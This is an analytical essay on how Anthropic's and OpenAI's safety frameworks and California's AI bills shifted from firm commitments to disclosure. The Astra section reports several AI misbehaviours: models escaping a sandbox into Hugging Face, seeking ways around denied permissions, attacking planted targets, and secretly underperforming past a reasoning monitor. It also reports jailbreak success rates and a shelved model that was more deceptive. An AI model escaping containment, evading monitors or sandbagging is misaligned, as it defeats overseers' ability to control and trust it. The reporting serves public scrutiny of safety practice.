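Version 3.0 also removed a requirement that might soon have applied. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model could do that job, version 2.2 required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy has neither the threshold nor the requirement. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk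 of sabotage by such models, although a report can be complete even if the risk it describes is unacceptable.

### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company promises to maintain these protections or stronger ones whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite weakened only the commitment to add stronger safeguards later and lowered none of the existing ones.

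The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic will grade its own progress but does not treat the goals as "hard commitments". By April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses internally. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. That explanation may sometimes depend on marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic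 must obtain a full outside review only if the report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

Three commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model of this kind, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

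These commitments reverse the default when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals. Under version 2, the pledge applied unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was passing a threshold without proper safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. It will often lack that evidence because AI companies keep their most advanced models secret, and it acknowledges that it will often be unable to tell whether a commitment applies.

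### The argument about careless rivals

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

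This is a good reason to make an exception for careless rivals, but version 2 already had one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains why he did not want to keep the pledge and use the exception when it applied. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's rewrite. He is married to the company's president, and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one for what was achievable and one for what would make the risk very low. He also expected that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

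Williams and Freund, who count 11 other companies with similar policies, worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return. Karnofsky hopes that competitors will copy the roadmaps and risk reports, and that outsiders will compare their quality.

The argument also relies on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself, and each has a commercial reason not to pause. OpenAI's rules also contain a competitor clause. If two developers each allow themselves to respond to the other, then once one lowers its safeguards, the other may do the same.

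Karnofsky doesn't think all developers would hold back even if they trusted one another. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the pledge was unlikely to restrain anyone but Anthropic, and a long pause could well have reduced Anthropic's influence without slowing AI much. This is a strong argument against a duty to pause alone in all circumstances, but a weaker one against short delays, which might set a leading company back only slightly.

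Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but argue that, if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign for regulation harder than it had by early 2026.

### Pressure to deny dangerous abilities

Anthropic's second reason is that the old policy could discourage honest judgments inside the company. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

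The tests left plenty of room for such pressure. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

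Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. It did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections without proof that they were necessary. Anthropic could take this precaution because the protections were feasible. At the next level, the same rule might have made the company pause for years because of an inconclusive test.

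Removing the penalty should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also means the admission has fewer consequences. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let someone with less at stake, such as an independent evaluator, decide whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many people in AI safety have social or financial ties to the company's staff. The new policy still leaves some incentive not to admit danger, since reaching the threshold for automated research triggers the duty to delay when Anthropic leads and can trigger an outside review.

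### Security that one company cannot achieve

The third reason is that some of the safeguards may not be achievable. In the announcement, Anthropic warns that the strongest ones "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cites RAND's judgment that the highest of the five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought they might need to protect models against states within about two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, or by restricting the models so severely that it amounts to a pause.

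RAND's remark is about the fifth level, but the recommendation that Anthropic no longer promises to follow on its own corresponds roughly to the fourth. Karnofsky's estimate covers state attackers more broadly, so the claim that the fourth level is unattainable rests mostly on his judgment.

Anthropic had also been more confident in public than in private. In version 2.2, it described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, when it announced version 3.0, it said it had recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. Karnofsky had doubted from early on that anyone could protect models from theft by states if powerful AI arrived soon.

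Even if the security is unattainable, that alone doesn't justify dropping the pledge. A promise to stop until a safeguard is ready only matters when the safeguard is hard to provide, and the original policy explicitly covered that case. To justify continuing without the safeguard, Anthropic has to rely on its other claim, that stopping while others continue would do more harm than good.

### How binding the pledge was

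Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always contained language allowing it to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes version 2 fairly but is generous to version 1.0. The exception in version 1.0 concerned imminent global catastrophe, and under a footnote, rivals' dangerous models did not count as an excuse. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pause even if others did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

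A commenter on his essay recalls that Anthropic employees called the policy binding more than a dozen times and urged outsiders to hold the company to its thresholds. Employees also told the commenter that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The commenter replied that such protection was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it, which is roughly what happened.

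The commenter had quoted earlier remarks by an Anthropic researcher, who objected to this reading of them. He had meant that the policy made clear when the company would pause, not that it could never change. The distinction is sound, since version 1.0 of the policy set out a procedure for amending it. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise to stop under difficult conditions if the company may withdraw it when those conditions approach. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples people gave.

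Comments on a website are weak evidence of what employees generally said, but the dates of the policy are more reliable. Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025. That March, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models, and version 2.2 repeated it in May. This does not show bad faith, because an internal proposal is not a company decision. But for a year, the public read an unqualified summary of the pledge while the person leading work on its replacement was arguing against it.

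Anthropic announced the change openly. The introduction to version 3.0 describes and explains the departure from the old approach, and Karnofsky calls the end of the implied commitment to pause the biggest change in the policy. The company's announcement is less direct. It explains at length why the old requirements were too hard for one company to meet alone, but does not use the word "pause".

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a published report can. They became more positive after studying the rewrite more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment that the company won't follow. They particularly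 value the information about models that Anthropic uses internally.

Their approval has limits. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They think the company could have promised more without conditions, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing a very capable model. Neither would require it to wait for competitors.

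### Later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and logged each revision. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where no commitment requires it. Anthropic could keep this promise by seriously considering a pause and deciding against it. It could also end a voluntary pause whenever it chose. Under version 1.0, it would first have had to put the required safeguards in place or amend the policy with its board's approval.

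Some of the revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every omission from a public risk report, but the company now has to give the full text to at least 200 employees rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. Anthropic said it needed to restrict some sensitive information as it grew.

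Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated research, which it had found hard to define precisely. Under version 3.4 of the policy, its models cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and looks likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double speed, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

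If AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount, overall progress would not double and this second test would not be met. Version 3.0 had described a model that could compress two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, the later definition is harder to meet, so the duties attached to it are harder to trigger. Anthropic says the threshold should mark the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing.

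## OpenAI's rules on models too dangerous to release

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, based its safety promise on grades of how dangerous its models were. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months after Anthropic's first policy, used four grades (low, medium, high and critical) and set limits on releasing models and developing them further. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI had to apply its own rules to a model that might have reached the critical grade.

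### Scores before and after mitigation

The 2023 framework covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model was to get two scores in each area.

The score before mitigation measured what the model could do if misused. OpenAI would test versions without safeguards, including some trained specifically for that misuse. To get the score after mitigation, it would add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and repeat the tests while trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

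Suppose a model without safeguards can find a new way into a well-protected phone with no human help. It scores "high" for cybersecurity risk. If safeguards limit testers to using the model to speed up a professional hacker's routine tasks, the score falls to "medium" and OpenAI may release it. If testers can still get the model to break in, OpenAI may continue developing it but must not release it. A model that starts at "critical" has to come down one level before OpenAI can make it more capable, and two levels before OpenAI can release it.

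OpenAI scored a model's risk before and after mitigation. It based its protection against theft on the score before mitigation, because someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its refusals.

Like Anthropic's pledge, the rule was a duty of conduct, and it was flexible from the start. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and noted that limiting a model to trusted users could count as a mitigation. The chief executive made the decisions by default and could act without the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own staff, although the board could reverse those decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but observed that it relied on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

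### What changed in April 2025

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, rather than scoring the risk after mitigation. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a written report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept the remaining risk.

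| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Score after mitigation is "medium" or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Score after mitigation is "high" or below | A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, which halts until OpenAI has specified them |
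| Competitors | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the scores | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available |

OpenAI describes repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain why, but one flaw is that a model that has learned to refuse will fail most tests of its hacking ability. Its score may therefore look reassuring even if a patient attacker with a new trick could still get it to use that ability. OpenAI can learn more by examining each safeguard separately, for instance by measuring how quickly its monitors catch a user who has got past the refusals.

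But the promise about release is now weaker, because the old rule set a fixed limit and "sufficiently" does not. In 2023, OpenAI would have broken its rule by releasing a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards on. Since 2025, it may release the same model if it judges that other measures, such as identity checks on customers, reduce the risk enough. The change is even clearer for persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. Nothing in the second version prevents OpenAI from releasing a model that could sway people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", though the first version would have rated such a model "high".

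Other parts became stricter. Under the 2023 rules, a model could reach "critical" in cybersecurity by building working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no system will ever do. Under the 2025 rules, it only has to do this for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the strongest precautions start sooner. As before, a model can also reach the threshold by carrying out novel attacks from start to finish given only a general goal. The instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards is also new in that form.

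OpenAI published the revision with a list of twelve key changes and gave reasons for several of them. The list doesn't say explicitly that the old limit on release has gone, so readers had to work out the most important consequence for themselves. OpenAI says it removed the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Yet in an update on its voluntary commitments two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had still given "medium" as the highest score at which it could release a model. It may have meant that a "medium" score never triggered any extra safeguards.

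### The clause about competitors

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area only if

- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
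- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. The last condition also limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed OpenAI's clause, neither could use it to make its safeguards weaker than the other's. Both could still weaken their safeguards until they were just stronger than those of the least careful developer, as long as each judged that its own step added little risk. Each company assesses only its own step, so these small risks can add up.

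Competitors' behaviour can also influence OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions applying. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival has already released a poorly protected model, the group could find that a new OpenAI model adds little to the danger and recommend release. This would not involve adjusting any requirement, so OpenAI would not have to acknowledge an adjustment.

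### A study that found no guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) checked sentence by sentence whether the framework's second version demands each action or only requests, encourages or allows it. They found that OpenAI requests tests for three of the 24 categories in an MIT catalogue of AI risks and demands them for none. They also concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

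The paper's method almost guarantees its conclusion, because it counts something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and no document that a company writes for itself could pass that test. The comparison with 24 categories is also a little unfair, because they include discrimination and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant these rules to cover. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI tests for some of these risks elsewhere. The paper also objects that the chief executive helps to lead the board committee that oversees such decisions, but its evidence is the 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who led it in September 2025.

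The findings of Coggins and colleagues also do not show that the 2025 version was weaker than the first. In 2023 OpenAI already allowed the release of "medium" models and let the chief executive decide without the advisory group. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the framework interacts with the law. By May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU.

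The central point still holds that the chief executive could reject the experts' advice and release a model without breaking the framework, and only the board could stop the release. OpenAI may behave carefully anyway, but the public has to rely on the company's judgment.

### Astra reaches the highest threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

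On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a stronger model that had no part in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

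OpenAI stopped part of the work. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Work that met the controls continued, and OpenAI monitored every use of Astra as an agent. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, it gave a fuller account:

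| Work | Status on 18 August |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
| The largest planned run of this kind | On hold |
| Astra training and tests that did not meet the new controls | A "significant number" still paused |
| Astra training and tests that met the controls | Continuing |
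| Smaller-scale training to study behaviour and check safeguards | Continuing |

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and wrote that the security changes had caused great cost and delay. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

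On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to receive that label. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. In the same statement, OpenAI declared that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for Astra to be released.

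OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, just under four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

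### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI's most prominent figure concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

This is an improvement, but the comparison probably overstates it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that includes cybersecurity. The attacker models that wrote the prompts were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. Only half the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped to produce Astra's training data. If the 91.5% comes from this set, as seems likely, a new attacker might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

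A determined attacker will also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸, or about 51%). With Sol, two attempts would have been enough. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that fails once may fail every time, so this only illustrates how quickly repeated attempts can make a success likely despite a high refusal rate.

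OpenAI's jailbreak tests, however, target the model on its own. In normal use, classifiers also screen the conversation and the company can restrict or ban accounts, so the whole system should stop more attacks than the model alone. The 91.5% figure does not measure how many more attacks the system would stop, how much damage a successful jailbreak would allow, or how many capable criminals will try. A judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk depends on all of these.

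Astra might also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target in the test system, outside the assigned task. Sol attacked such targets 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even 300 runs without an attack would be compatible, by the rule of three, with an attack rate of 1%. Astra did fail other tests. When it met an obstacle such as a denied permission, it looked for a way around it in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol.

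Monitoring, the next safeguard, has become harder. OpenAI told both models to deliberately give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing it. A monitor that read only the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it would do this unprompted. But every version of the framework relies on tests of what a model can do. The tests found Astra's hacking ability, so underperformance can't have hidden it, but it could matter for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI placed Astra below the High threshold.

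### Did the release follow the rules?

Astra's release could not break the 2023 rule, because that rule was no longer in force. The release might have been allowed under it anyway. OpenAI withheld the most advanced cybersecurity uses from the general public, and the first framework counted restricted access as a possible mitigation. If the public version, with all its safeguards on, gave hackers no more than "medium" help, the old rule would have allowed its release.

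A sceptic would reply that OpenAI gave the public a model able to attack well-protected systems, and that about one in twelve jailbreaks got past the model itself. Under the old rule, a score after mitigation would have settled the argument, but OpenAI stopped producing such scores in 2025, so outsiders can't settle it.

The 2025 rule on release is easier to apply. OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards were sufficient, and it did, so it met the rule. It did not invoke the competitor clause in its statement of 1 September. Because the rule leaves the standard to OpenAI, someone who thinks the remaining risk is too high can dispute the judgment but can't point to a limit that Astra exceeded.

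OpenAI's conduct during development is more questionable. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework also requires caution with models that are only forecast to become Critical, so on a strict reading OpenAI had to stop all further development of Astra on 7 August until the new standard was ready. Instead, it paused the work that lacked protection and continued the rest. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so some of the work continued while the company was still putting them in place.

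OpenAI can answer that the halt applies only once it knows a model is Critical, and that it had its safeguards by the time it reached that conclusion on 1 September. The work that continued in August was also subject to stricter controls, and the halt is presumably meant to ensure such controls. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the duty to stop depend on when OpenAI finishes its own assessment. The first framework was firmer. In its worked example, a forecast that a model would become "critical" within six months was enough to stop training until mitigations were in place.

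In August, OpenAI appears to have reinterpreted the 2025 rule, which required it to halt a model's development, as requiring a pause only in the parts of development that lacked protection. That may have been sensible, since stopping everything would also have stopped tests of the safeguards. OpenAI described what it was doing at each stage but did not explain how a partial pause met the requirement to halt.

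### The promised rewrite and a shelved model

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it did not do so in time for Astra. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models can do. Constantin reports that the company thinks the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks after making the promise, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing definition.

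OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the safeguards the company uses in practice at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. Until a new framework replaces the old one, nobody can check whether OpenAI has kept the duty to halt in writing.

Who will apply the rules is also in dispute. The 2023 framework made OpenAI's preparedness team responsible for running the tests and warning of future dangers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI responded that it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

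OpenAI's internal standards can still stop a release. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. These failings were relevant to the decision because, under the 2025 framework, evidence that a model stays within its instructions can help show that its safeguards are sufficient.

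OpenAI gave up a planned product within weeks of its launch date, which is better evidence of restraint than any written commitment. The decision does not show where the limit lies, because OpenAI had not committed to a particular score on those tests in its framework. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

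## Frontier AI laws from assurance to disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI could change their safety rules because they had written the rules themselves. Legislators in California and New York tried to set a standard that developers could not change, and voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both states ended up with laws that mainly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them. The EU goes further by requiring that the remaining risk be acceptable, but it lets developers make the first judgment of what is acceptable.

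### Three versions of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, addressed harm on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Its later versions applied mainly to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

The March version required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If they decided they could, they had to certify this under penalty of perjury, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing.

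This was the strictest wording the bill ever had, but a developer that could not exclude the possibility could still train its model. It first had to add safeguards, including protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and it could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. A developer that excluded the possibility in good faith but was wrong still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other rules.

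By June, the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) contains the text with the committee's proposed amendments. The bill's only explanation of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The committee also made the bill stricter by removing the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so every model above the cost threshold needed a protocol.

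In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required the protocol to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk.

| Version | Main duty | Ban on release | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | If an unreasonable risk remains | Developer certifies under penalty of perjury |
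| June 2024 | Provide reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | If there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | The same, plus outside certification from 2028 |
| August 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | If there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable critical harm | Signed statement, plus yearly outside audits from 2026 |

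In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the August change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing liability law.

### Assurance about a result and care in conduct

Suppose a developer hires experts to try to get its new model to help with nerve agents. They fail in all 3,000 attempts. The developer releases the model with filters and monitoring as good as any in the industry. Six months later, someone finds a trick nobody had thought of and uses the model's help to kill many people.

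Under a reasonable assurance standard, a court would have to ask how much confidence the evidence justified before release. By the rule of three, 3,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as one in a thousand. If malicious users try 20,000 times a year, about 20 attempts could succeed. A court might well decide that such tests could not provide assurance, even if no developer knew how to run better ones. In that case, the company should not have released the model.

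Under a reasonable care standard, the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done in the same position. This company would probably win, because it tested thoroughly and its safeguards matched the best available. The final bill's considerations for judging care included the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. Because of that last consideration, a company could defend poor tests by showing that its competitors' tests were also poor.

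That defence would not always work, because the bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". American courts have sometimes found a whole industry's habits too lax. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most tug owners did without them. But radios were already on sale, and a court would find it harder to blame an AI developer for not using a test that nobody has invented.

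The final version of SB 1047 also kept its ban on release, which depended on the model's risk and not the developer's conduct. California's attorney general could have argued that a company broke the ban by releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The company would have replied that a risk nobody could have discovered was not unreasonable. No court has ruled on these arguments, because the bill never became law.

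*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, concludes that reasonable assurance probably required more of developers, while reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. It predicted that the change from assurance to care would make safety less rigorous and the law more certain. California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so part of the August duty restated one that developers already had. The bill would have added detail on what care meant for an AI developer and required annual audits to check compliance.

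Another August amendment probably mattered more than the change of wording. The earlier text would have let the attorney general seek fines for careless practices before anyone was hurt. The final text allowed fines only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped its tests without causing either could not have been fined, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply. Brookings reports that Anthropic had requested the amendment.

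### A guarantee the bill did not demand

Many opponents described SB 1047 as much stricter than it was. According to Brookings, they commonly claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech objected in a letter that this was "virtually impossible". They were right that nobody could guarantee this, but when they published the letter, the bill required reasonable assurance, which it expressly said did not mean full certainty.

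Brookings thinks this misreading "likely played a role" in the removal of reasonable assurance. It infers this from the order of events, and Calvin gives a reason that does not depend on any misreading. The critics also had a better case in March, when the bill's wording referred to excluding a possibility and false certification was punishable as perjury. Even then, a developer that could not exclude the possibility had another lawful route to release, and an honest mistake was not perjury.

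Opponents of the California bill said it set an absolute safety standard, which it never did, and their objection to that standard counted against the weaker one the bill did contain. This complicates any history of weakening safety promises, because someone who remembered only the debate might think that California had demanded a guarantee and then backed down.

### A veto for other reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not claim that the bill asked for the impossible,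 nor did he criticise its duty of reasonable care.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The Legislature acknowledges in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law, so the objection Newsom put first in 2024 also applies to SB 53. The two bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

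### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it,
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments,
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and
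- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework.

The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a high chance of catastrophe, follow it, report the results honestly and still comply fully with the law. Taking due care was a duty in SB 1047, but SB 53 mentions it only in the opening statement of purpose, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

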